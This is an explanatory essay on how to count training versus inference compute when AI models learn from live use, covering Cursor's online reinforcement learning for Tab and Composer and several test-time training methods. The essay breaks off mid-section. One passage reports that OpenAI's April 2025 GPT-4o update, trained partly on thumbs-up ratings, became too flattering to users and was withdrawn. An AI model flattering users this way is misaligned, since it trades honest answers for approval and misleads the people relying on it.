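# Dividing compute between training and inference when AI models learn from deployment

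## Training compute, inference compute and why they were counted separately

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model, and inference compute is the number used to run it afterwards, when people use it. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication or an addition. Researchers and regulators have counted the two separately. The EU AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models whose training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of how much compute is used to serve them.

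The separation is based on the assumption that a developer finishes training a model before the public uses it. Some developers now keep changing a model while it is in service and train it on output it produced during that time. Anyone who has to state or check a training-compute figure for such a model must decide which operations to count, and few published texts address that decision directly.

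### What the computer does with one token

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the computer runs tokens through the procedure and gets a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass.

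Training adds two steps, the backward pass and the weight update. The training program first compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes the loss, a single number that measures the error. In the backward pass, it works back from the loss through the model's calculations to find how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. These results are called gradients. In the weight update, the program uses them to shift each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment.

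Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, for which *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, counts one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A forward pass through a model with N weights therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much, 4N, because the computer needs two sets of gradients, one for the weights and one for the inputs to each layer, which it passes back to the layer before. The two passes together take about 6N. (If a developer freezes some of the weights, the computer doesn't need gradients for them, and the compute per token falls from 6 FLOP to 4 for each frozen weight.) Updating the weights takes only a few more operations per weight for a whole batch, which may hold half a million tokens, so estimates leave it out.

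Multiplying by the number of tokens, D, gives the two approximations on which most compute estimates rest:

- serving: about 2ND FLOP, where D counts the tokens that the model reads and writes for its users;
- training: about 6ND FLOP, where D counts the tokens on which the developer trains it.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, also multiplied the compute for a forward pass by three to get the compute for a full training step. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), which tests methods for studying how models scale, still builds on the factor of 6.

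N counts only active parameters, because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of their weights. The formulas also leave out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted part grows with the length of the text but is usually small. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the simple formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. They warn that training mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would require the detailed calculation. This may come to matter for assistants that read large bodies of code.

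Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹²), or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. An NVIDIA A100 chip running at peak speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so training would occupy more than 600 of these chips for a week, and longer in practice because no training run keeps its chips at peak speed. If a user sends the model 1,500 tokens and gets 500 back, that request takes 2 × 10¹⁰ × 2,000, or 4 × 10¹³ FLOP, one three-billionth of the training compute. At ten million such requests a day, inference would match the training compute in 300 days. Whatever the model's size, inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on.

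### Train, freeze, serve

Until recently the two formulas applied to separate periods. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, divides the life of a model into development and deployment. During development, the developer chooses an architecture, gathers data and runs pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which the model learns to predict text. Shorter stages of tuning follow. The developer then freezes the weights and deploys the model, and every reply comes from a copy of those weights. Serving can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute than training, according to the article, but it does not change the weights.

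In that sequence, the training total is fixed before release, because N and D stop changing at the last update. A developer who has planned the run knows both roughly beforehand. According to Erben and colleagues, the estimate is very uncertain three to twelve months before training, when the developer plans its data centres. It becomes dependable in the last days or weeks before training, when the developer commits the chips, and exact when the run ends. The serving total is close to zero on release day and has no comparable point at which it becomes fixed, because its growth depends on how many people use the model.

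Training compute can be known before a model is released, which suits a regulator who wants to act before release. It is useful only if it also carries information about the model, and the argument that it does relies on scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls smoothly as a power of the compute spent, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. The trend held over many orders of magnitude, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks.

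Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add practical reasons for using training compute. It is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. A threshold based on it is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. Training compute also rises with spending, so a threshold set high enough does not affect small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy for risk and want regulators to use it as a first filter, followed by closer tests of the model. One reason is that tuning after pre-training can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would.

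The case for leaving out serving compute is made less often, but it follows from the same reasoning. If the weights are frozen, two models with the same training are equally capable even if one is more popular, so adding serving compute to the total would measure their popularity. (Popularity may also matter for risk, and Heim and Koessler suggest the number of users as a possible companion measure.) The argument is sound as long as a serving pass (a forward pass run to answer a user) never changes what the model can do.

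### Inference inside training

Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that now commonly follows pre-training, mixed training and inference computation inside the laboratory before anyone trained on live use. The developer gives the model a batch of problems, and the model generates one or more attempts at each. A scoring program, a second model or a person then scores the attempts, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The updated model generates the next batch of attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that pre-training uses fixed data, whereas in reinforcement learning every update changes the model, so the developer has to keep generating fresh attempts.

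Generating an attempt is inference, since the model runs forward passes and writes out tokens just as it would for a customer, but researchers count the compute as training compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) calculates the total compute for RL post-training as the sum of the compute used to generate attempts, update the weights and run the model that scores the attempts.

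The inference part can be large. In the measurements that the survey collects, generation takes from roughly 70 per cent to over 90 per cent of the time of each training step. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) reports a typical step of about 413 seconds, with some 300 spent generating answers, 85 judging them and about 10 on the update, although there a large fixed model wrote the answers and the model in training was a small helper. Shares of time overstate generation's share of FLOP, because a model writes its tokens one after another, which uses chips inefficiently. By the approximations above, a token generated once and trained on once takes 2N FLOP to generate and 6N to learn from, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. The share rises when the developer discards most attempts or uses a lot of compute on each. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing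 itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues put the search behind each move at about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and the training on that move at about 10¹¹, a ratio of more than 500 to 1.

The trainer usually does not reuse the forward pass that produced the attempt. *MOLT* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, explains that the developer runs two copies of the model, one to generate and one to train, and that the training copy has to recompute the probabilities of every token. An update pass, meaning a forward and a backward pass run to change the weights, therefore takes the full 6N, in addition to the 2N already used to generate the attempt.

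As long as all of this happened before release, training and serving remained distinct. The developer paid for every attempt and generated it only for training, and the training total was still final on release day. The amounts of compute were also modest at first. Heim and Koessler wrote that tuning after pre-training usually took around 1 per cent of pre-training compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. A year later Erben and colleagues cited an estimate of about 20 per cent for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and said they would not have predicted it.

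### A reply at noon, an update at five

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a function at noon. The assistant is the 10-billion-parameter model from the example above, and her request and the reply total 2,000 tokens, so the serving pass uses 4 × 10¹³ FLOP. She keeps the repair. At five o'clock, the developer's training program treats the kept repair as a success and runs an update pass over the same 2,000 tokens, using 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. By evening, the programmer is using a slightly different model. This schedule is realistic. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the software company Cursor can ship a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours.

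The operations at five o'clock are training compute on any definition. The ones at noon are harder to classify. They produced a customer's answer, and the server would have carried them out even if the developer had never trained on anything. But they also generated the attempt from which the model then learned, and the developer would have counted them as training if the same model had produced the same 2,000 tokens in a laboratory exercise. Including the noon pass raises the training compute for this exchange by a third, and by more if the assistant served many other replies that the training program examined and discarded.

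When a model keeps learning after release, its training compute can no longer be totalled on release day. Erben and colleagues foresee models that are trained continuously, with compute building up over long periods without a clear start or end. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to models that learned from a fixed collection of web text, so those laws can't be used to work out how much capability a model gains from compute spent generating replies.

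The problem arises in three situations. In learning from user sessions, the developer updates the model on records of its live use, as in the noon example. In learning from self-generated attempts, the model tries to solve problems and trains on the attempts that score well, with no user involved. In test-time training, the system changes some of the model's weights while still working on a particular request.

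### More compute per answer, with the weights unchanged

These situations differ from inference scaling, which means spending more compute on each answer, such as by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning or by sampling many answers and choosing the best. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 brought the practice to wide attention in 2024. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that it threatens compute thresholds. On his rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pre-training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute might perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. He acknowledges that many techniques stop helping well before that point, and that the gains are greatest where answers can be checked, as in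 mathematics and programming. He also accepts that regulators cannot simply add inference compute to the total, because thresholds are meant to identify "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and a combined figure would depend on what each user does.

That is a serious objection to thresholds, but it doesn't make training compute harder to count. However long o1 reasons about a question, its weights don't change, so its training total doesn't either. The total is still correct, though it is now a poorer guide to what the model can do. In the noon example, the total itself is in doubt. The two cases differ in whether the answer leads to a change in any weight, then or later.

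Erben and colleagues exclude inference scaling by a model's users from the training total, but would include the same techniques once a developer builds them into training. A single reply can fit both descriptions. If the coding assistant writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning at noon and the developer trains on them at five, about 10¹⁵ FLOP of serving compute could be counted either way, compared with 4 × 10¹³ FLOP for the short reply.

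## How user sessions become training data

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has described in some detail how it trains two of them on its users' sessions. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit as she types, and Composer carries out whole coding tasks on request. Cursor published its accounts of this training before SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

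### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Tab is the simpler of the two because the user's reaction is a single key press. The model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. If its confidence is high enough, the editor shows its prediction, and the user can press Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

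Cursor used reinforcement learning to change Tab's weights so that the model would make fewer bad suggestions. It could instead have left the model unchanged and added a small filter to block suggestions the user would probably reject, an approach a programmer found in GitHub's Copilot in 2022.

Jain explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which equals p − 0.25. Showing a suggestion therefore pays only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 per cent. (The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and any further suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

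The training program then has to find the change in the weights that would raise the average reward. It uses a result called the policy gradient theorem, in which "policy" means the model regarded as a rule for choosing actions:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the user's code, a for the model's action, π for the probability the model assigned to that action, R for the reward and J for the average reward. E is an average over these states and actions. In practice, the program calculates how each weight would have to change to make a logged suggestion more probable, multiplies the result by the reward, and averages over the batch. This makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

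The average is correct only if the actions came from the model that the program is updating, so the method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model or nearly the same version. After one update, all the logged suggestions come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users and record how they respond to its suggestions. Jain says that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million arrive in that time, although Jain does not say how many of them Cursor trains on. The Tab model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

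On-policy training makes serving a step in the training algorithm. When Cursor's Tab model answers customers' requests, it produces the fresh attempts that a laboratory would have to pay for, and without them training would soon run out of usable data. But Cursor would have run roughly as many forward passes to serve customers even if it had stopped updating Tab.

### One cycle of Composer

A Composer session is longer than a Tab suggestion. The model reads files, runs commands and edits code, often over many turns. Cursor first trains it on simulated sessions, but Jackson and colleagues explain that the programmer is much harder to simulate than the computer. Training on live sessions avoids having to simulate the programmer. Each five-hour cycle begins with billions of tokens from people using the current checkpoint.

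When the programmer from the earlier example asks for her repair at noon, the servers run the current checkpoint on her request as they would for any customer, regardless of what Cursor does with the session afterwards.

Meanwhile, the editor records her reaction. Software on her machine translates what she does into signals, and a data pipeline carries them to the training system. These steps move and store data without running the model, so they add almost no FLOP. Cursor would presumably keep some of the records anyway, to bill customers and find faults.

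Next, the developer turns the reaction into a reward. Federico Cassano (who led the research on a later version, Composer 2) says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or unhappy with a particular reply. He declined to describe the reward signal in Cursor's simulated training. A reward based on a simple rule, such as whether an edit stays in the code, takes hardly any compute, but having another model read and score the exchange requires forward passes that are run only for training.

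Turning a session into training data can take several model passes. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system in which a judge model reads each reply along with what followed it, such as the user's next message or the result of a command. The judge rates the reply as good, bad or neither several times, and the majority rating sets the reward. Because the judge runs on a separate server and doesn't keep users waiting, the developer can use a stronger model for it than the one that serves the user. If the user's message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also writes a hint. The served model then runs again with the hint in its prompt, and the training program uses the resulting probabilities as a target.

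The developer also selects which sessions to train on. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Discarded examples earned no negative reward, so training made the model more likely to send invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and giving them a negative reward. Selecting sessions by a simple rule takes little compute, and developers do it only for training.

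The training program then runs update passes over the selected tokens and adjusts all the model's weights. These passes use three times as many FLOP per token as the serving pass. According to Jackson and colleagues, user feedback is so noisy that each step needs a large batch. Cassano adds that the chips sit idle for long periods because the next update has to wait for sessions with the new checkpoint. Multiplying chip-hours by normal training speed would therefore overstate the FLOP used.

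Before release, Cursor runs a set of tests on the new checkpoint. One of them, CursorBench, consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model carries out each task just as it would for a customer, so the tests consist of forward passes. It is debatable whether they count as training compute. Cursor repeats them several times a day only because it keeps updating the model, but they don't change any weights.

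If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint by copying its weights to the serving machines, which takes very little computation. In the simulated training of Composer 2, Cursor sent only the differences from the previous version, a few gigabytes for a model of about a trillion parameters. Cassano says the live cycle uses the same technology. The programmer's next request goes to the new checkpoint, and her reaction to the response can enter the next batch.

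Cursor measured the improvement in Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. The model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to persist in the user's code. Users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

Cursor does not publish how many FLOP it uses for serving, scoring and updating. The closest figure is a breakdown of Composer 2's training compute. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a Cursor vice-president as saying that about a quarter of the compute went into the open-weight model Cursor started from, and the rest into Cursor's own training. He did not say how much of that training was live and how much was simulated.

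The live part of training is probably small so far. Cassano says a model has to be good before anyone will use it and react to it, so Cursor first teaches it to reason and use tools in simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran inference for Composer 2's training, adds in the same interview that a simulation can run one task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, whereas a user provides only one attempt. He calls live training the "cherry on top". *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor also used simulated sessions for its next model's reinforcement learning.

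### Why the forward pass runs again

Training on a user session begins with a forward pass over text that the model already processed while serving the user. The training program repeats this work because calculating the gradients in the backward pass requires the activations, which are the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. The server doesn't need most activations once the next layer has run, so it overwrites them and keeps only the part that attention will need for later tokens.

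Keeping all the activations would take an enormous amount of storage. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and each produces 7,000 numbers per token at two bytes per number. One set of layer outputs then takes up 840 kilobytes per token, or 840 terabytes for a billion tokens, and a backward pass normally uses several such sets. The tokens themselves would fit into about four gigabytes. The developer would also have to store activations for every session that might be useful, because nobody knows during a session whether the training program will select it.

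Cassano gives a different reason. In Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor generated attempts and updated the model at the same time, so the version that wrote an attempt could be several updates behind the version in training, and its token probabilities were out of date.

In the live cycle, Cursor keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, so this difference between versions mostly disappears. But even with identical weights, the serving and training systems calculate slightly different probabilities. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digits. In a mixture-of-experts model, this small difference may send a token to a different expert (a part of the model). The training program would then adjust weights that weren't used to produce the reply.

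Cursor solved this for Composer 2 by saving a small part of the original pass. The inference software records which experts it used for each token, as a list of whole numbers. When the training program repeats the pass, it uses the same experts, except for a few it filters out as implausible, and recalculates everything else. In Jain's account of Tab, the training program also calculates each suggestion's probability from logged data.

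The repetition makes part of the count easier, because update passes are a separate job and a developer can add them up from the training records alone. In Composer 2's case, the backward passes ran only on the training cluster.

### A training role that comes later

When a programmer asks Cursor to fix her code, the chips do the same computation whether she keeps the fix, deletes it, or Cursor later leaves it out of its training data. The FLOP used could be measured exactly during the pass, but nobody could determine from that measurement whether the pass had generated training data.

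How soon a session can be used for training depends partly on how quickly the user reacts. With code completion, the reaction comes within seconds. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which reproduces the method of Cursor's Tab with open software, treats a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed the Tab key within ten seconds. Composer's users react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect delays of several hours once the model works on longer tasks in the background. After the user reacts, a session may still wait in storage. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes live learning for any assistant with a chat interface, collects sessions in a buffer and trains on them asynchronously.

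Whether a session becomes useful training data depends as much on the developer's choices as on the user's reaction. When Cursor stopped discarding broken tool commands, sessions containing them became training data, although the inference behind these sessions was no different from before. If a checkpoint fails its tests, the sessions used to train it contribute only to a model that no customer will use.

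Even afterwards, it can be debatable whether the serving pass for a request produced training data. Under Jain's simplified reward, a request that led to no suggestion has a reward of zero and adds nothing to the sum in the policy gradient, so the training program can skip the update pass for that request. But the gradient is an average over all requests, so the program must still count the ones it skips.

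A developer can label some requests as eligible or ineligible for training before the model responds. *OpenClaw-RL* describes software that does this as each request arrives. The agent's main replies may become training examples, but side requests, such as those for organising its memory, never do. RLinf suggests starting live training with users who have opted in, and a server could also identify these users in advance. These labels let a developer calculate an upper limit on the serving compute that also produced training data. The actual amount may be lower. In *OpenClaw-RL*, for example, the judge cannot score a reply unless a further message or result follows it. To find the actual amount, the developer has to compare the finished training batches with the session logs.

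The same chip can serve customers at one time and produce training data at another, so knowing which chip did the work isn't enough to classify the compute as training or inference. While training Composer 2, Cursor took chips that normally served Composer 1.5 to customers and used them in quiet hours to generate simulated sessions.

### Slower ways of learning from users

Developers can also use feedback from users on a slower cycle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released five major updates in about a year. For each one, it trained the model on examples of good replies and then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,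 describes such clicks as part of how the company teaches its models in general.

The users had rated replies that ChatGPT gave them in ordinary use, but during reinforcement learning the model learned from new replies that it wrote for training. OpenAI ran separate forward passes to generate them, and those passes are training compute in the usual way. The earlier serving passes only gave users something to rate, so there is much less reason to count them as training than to count the noon pass at Cursor, where the model learns from the served reply itself.

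Each update also has a clearer beginning and end. OpenAI released the April version of ChatGPT on the 24th and 25th. Users found it too flattering, and on the 28th OpenAI began to withdraw it, which took about a day. The company believes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Its standard tests and a small A/B test had looked good. ChatGPT then ran on an earlier version, whose weights did not include the results of the compute used for the April update. A developer who releases several checkpoints a day would need much more detailed records to tell which updates went into the version in use.

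*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model in production. The developers take prompts from live traffic, preferring those on which the model's replies get low or very uneven scores from a reward model. They have the model generate replies to these prompts separately, train it on those replies, and use A/B tests to see whether engagement improves. They report that this "semi-online" method works when the prompts come from conversations with a similar version of the model and the training rounds follow each other quickly.

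A developer may instead train on the logged conversations themselves. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes training entirely on records of a model's interactions during normal use, without access to the users' systems. As at Cursor, the forward passes that serve users also generate training material, whether the developer retrains occasionally or as often as Cursor does.

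*OLIVIA* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and trains only a small layer that chooses the agent's next action, using feedback from each choice. Updating that layer takes very little compute, but producing its input takes a full forward pass through the frozen model. Counting every serving pass that leads to an update as training would be too broad here, because the training total would include much of the compute used to run a large model whose weights never change.

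### How common the practice is

Few companies seem to update their models frequently from live sessions. In September 2025 Jain called Cursor's approach "unusual" and said that most other providers trained on static datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, from March 2026, still describes the dominant approach as offline, with the model fixed once it is deployed. Both accounts are impressions from people presenting an alternative, and nobody seems to have surveyed developers. Companies may also train on live sessions without announcing it.

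Most of the other examples are research systems. RLinf called Tab the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a production service, but did not have enough users to reproduce it fully, so it had another language model score code completions from 0 to 10. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 after training on about 3,000 examples. Wang and colleagues also simulated their users, and found that their model adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions. The software is available, but these experiments provide little evidence of how well it works with real people.

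Probably only companies with a lot of traffic can use the method on a large model. Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make any progress, and few companies have millions of sessions to learn from. Cassano nevertheless recommends training to any company whose product generates many tokens. Dzhulgakov considers it a normal step in developing AI applications, though his company sells the infrastructure for it.

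It is uncertain whether Cursor still trains on live sessions under its new owner. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained Grok 4.7 together, in a longer reinforcement learning run that focused on harder tasks lasting several hours. Each cycle of live training on such tasks would take longer than the five hours it took in early 2026. Cassano expected the interval between checkpoints to grow again as sessions became longer, because the developer has to wait for the user to judge the finished work.

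## Learning from self-generated attempts and during a request

Cursor can't train on a session until the programmer has reacted to it, which may take hours. Researchers have built systems that don't wait for users, because they train on the request itself or on the model's own attempts at a problem. Several of these systems update the model's weights before the user gets an answer, which is called test-time training. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the 1970s, when statisticians fitted a model to the data points nearest each new case before making a prediction.

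### An adapter for one puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two to seven worked examples of a rule that turns one grid into another, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a puzzle's worked examples before it attempted the puzzle.

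A handful of examples is too few to train on, so the program makes more exercises from them. It hides the answer to one example and has the model predict it from the others, then repeats this for each example, so it doesn't need the answer to the puzzle itself. It also rotates and flips the grids, swaps colours and changes the order of the examples, making up to 250 exercises per puzzle in total.

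The training leaves the model's own weights alone and changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In the usual kind, called LoRA, the program takes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling constant. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-128 adapter for it has about one million. The program goes through the exercises twice, answers the puzzle with the adapted model, and starts the next puzzle with a new adapter.

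The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they had already trained on artificial puzzles in the ordinary way. It solved 18.3 per cent of ARC's public validation puzzles without test-time training and 47.1 per cent with it. For the second result, the model also answered rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle and the program picked the most common answers, so the adapters may not account for the whole gain.

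Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100 chip, or about seven minutes per puzzle. Each puzzle used at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the amount the chip would perform in that time at peak speed. The programmer's noon request in the earlier example used 4 × 10¹³ FLOP.

This score has since been surpassed. Akyürek and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8 per cent on the same puzzles, and they acknowledge that Llama 3 may have seen some of them during pre-training. Researchers still use the method. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, that trains a rank-8 adapter for 50 steps on each puzzle's examples before searching for a solution. The methods compared in that paper had 12 hours on four small NVIDIA L4 chips, or 24 chip-minutes for each of the 120 puzzles in the main test.

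### Weights that change as the model reads

A standard language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so each token takes more compute as the text gets longer. Tandon and colleagues built a model that compares each new token with only the last 8,000 or so and stores information from earlier text in some of its weights.

After every batch of about 1,000 tokens, the program measures how well the model predicted them and takes a gradient step:

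Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here b is the number of tokens in the batch, ℓₜ is the loss on token t, and η sets the size of the step. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to 128 updates. When the model writes a long reply, the program takes another step after every b tokens. The updates affect only the MLP layers (which process each token by itself) in the last quarter of the network. Each updated layer is paired with a frozen one to preserve what the model learned in pre-training.

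This model needs starting weights that predict well after the updates, which ordinary pre-training doesn't optimize for. The researchers therefore trained it in two loops. The inner loop runs the updates above on one training text. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights W₀ to lower the average loss during the inner loop. This requires gradients of gradients, which are slow to compute. On texts of 8,000 tokens, training took 3.4 times as long as for a standard model.

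The finished model, which had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 164 billion tokens, predicted text slightly better than a standard model at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast. But it was bad at retrieving details, finding a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the standard model.

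Compute is harder to count in this design than in Cursor's, where the update passes are a separate job with its own records. When Tandon and colleagues' model processes a prompt, the same forward pass serves the user's request and computes the loss for the update. The update then adds only a backward pass through a quarter of the network, which takes at most about N FLOP per token on top of the forward pass's 2N. For tokens that the model generates, the program also runs a second forward pass, because the update has to wait until the batch is full. Processing a prompt therefore takes up to 3N FLOP per token and generating text takes up to 5N, all on the same machine while the user waits.

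It's also debatable whether such updates are training at all. In earlier designs, known as TTT layers, each layer contains a small model. The network calculates two lists of numbers from each token, a "key" and a "value", and the small model learns to predict the value from the key. Titans, a well-known design of this kind, is built around the same task. Tandon and colleagues point out that if the small model is linear, its gradient step is the same calculation as in DeltaNet, which most researchers describe as a network with a memory. A further change to the formula gives linear attention. Because one can equally call the changing numbers a hidden state, meaning working memory that the network overwrites as it reads, Akyürek and colleagues treat "test-time training" as having a related but distinct meaning when applied to these layers.

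The large language model Kimi Linear uses Gated DeltaNet, a close relative, so a rule that counted every gradient step as training would cover models that people don't usually think of as learning after release. A developer could also avoid the rule by describing the same arithmetic as a memory update.

### Practising on a problem before answering it

Some problems have no worked examples but have a way of scoring an answer. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on one such problem at a time. Their system, TTT-Discover, runs 50 rounds. In each round, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts, each containing reasoning and code. A program scores the code, for example by how fast it runs, and TTT-Discover then updates a rank-32 adapter once on the whole batch. The updated model makes the next 512 attempts.

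Many attempts start from an earlier solution. The program keeps all solutions in a buffer and gives priority to those that scored well or led to better ones, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

The training objective also differs from the usual one. Cursor wants a model whose suggestions are good on average, but here one excellent solution is enough, even if the other 25,599 attempts are poor. The program therefore maximises log E[e^(βR)] instead of the average reward E[R]. Each attempt then counts in proportion to e^(βR), so if β is 3, an attempt with a reward of 2 counts about 20 times as much as one with a reward of 1. A large β makes training unstable in the early rounds, so the program adjusts β during training.

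In a past competition to write fast code for a calculation used in protein-structure prediction, the system's best program ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, against 1,371 for the best human entry. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, an open question in number theory, the system lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It did not beat the record on a second mathematical inequality, and in another code competition its programs were no faster than the best human entry.

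To show that the training helped, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave the frozen model 25,600 attempts. Its best program in the code competition took 5,390 microseconds. On the Erdős problem, though, it reached 0.380906, which also beat the previous record. The two models made the same number of attempts but did not use the same compute. Training on every attempt roughly triples the FLOP, even with an adapter, so a frozen model with the same compute could have made over 75,000 attempts. The extra attempts might have narrowed the small gap on the Erdős problem, but they seem unlikely to have made the competition program more than four times as fast.

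*CURIO* (2026) applies the same kind of test-time training to seven problems, including the Erdős one. The model writes a Python program, and a fixed scoring procedure turns the result into a reward.

Most questions come without a scorer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the scorer with a vote. The model answers a question 64 times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. To save compute, the program trains on only 32 of the 64 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, without being given any answers.

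The model improved beyond its own majority vote, which might seem like the limit. As training went on, both the individual answers and the vote improved, so the vote provided better rewards for the next update. Training on one set of questions also improved results on the others.

The method depends on the majority answer being right often enough. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, fell from 0.8 per cent to zero on AIME. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer makes the model give it more often, so it wins later votes by a larger margin. The paper proposes checking answers with software tools. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal account of when such votes are reliable.

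Zuo and colleagues trained their model on a whole set of questions and then tested it. Their system resembles a service that collects a day's questions, trains on them overnight and answers better the next morning, whereas TTT-Discover responds to a single user's request.

### Training material that the model writes

A model can also write its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of the passage's implications. The method trains a LoRA adapter on the list and the passage, then tests the model on questions about the passage without showing it again.

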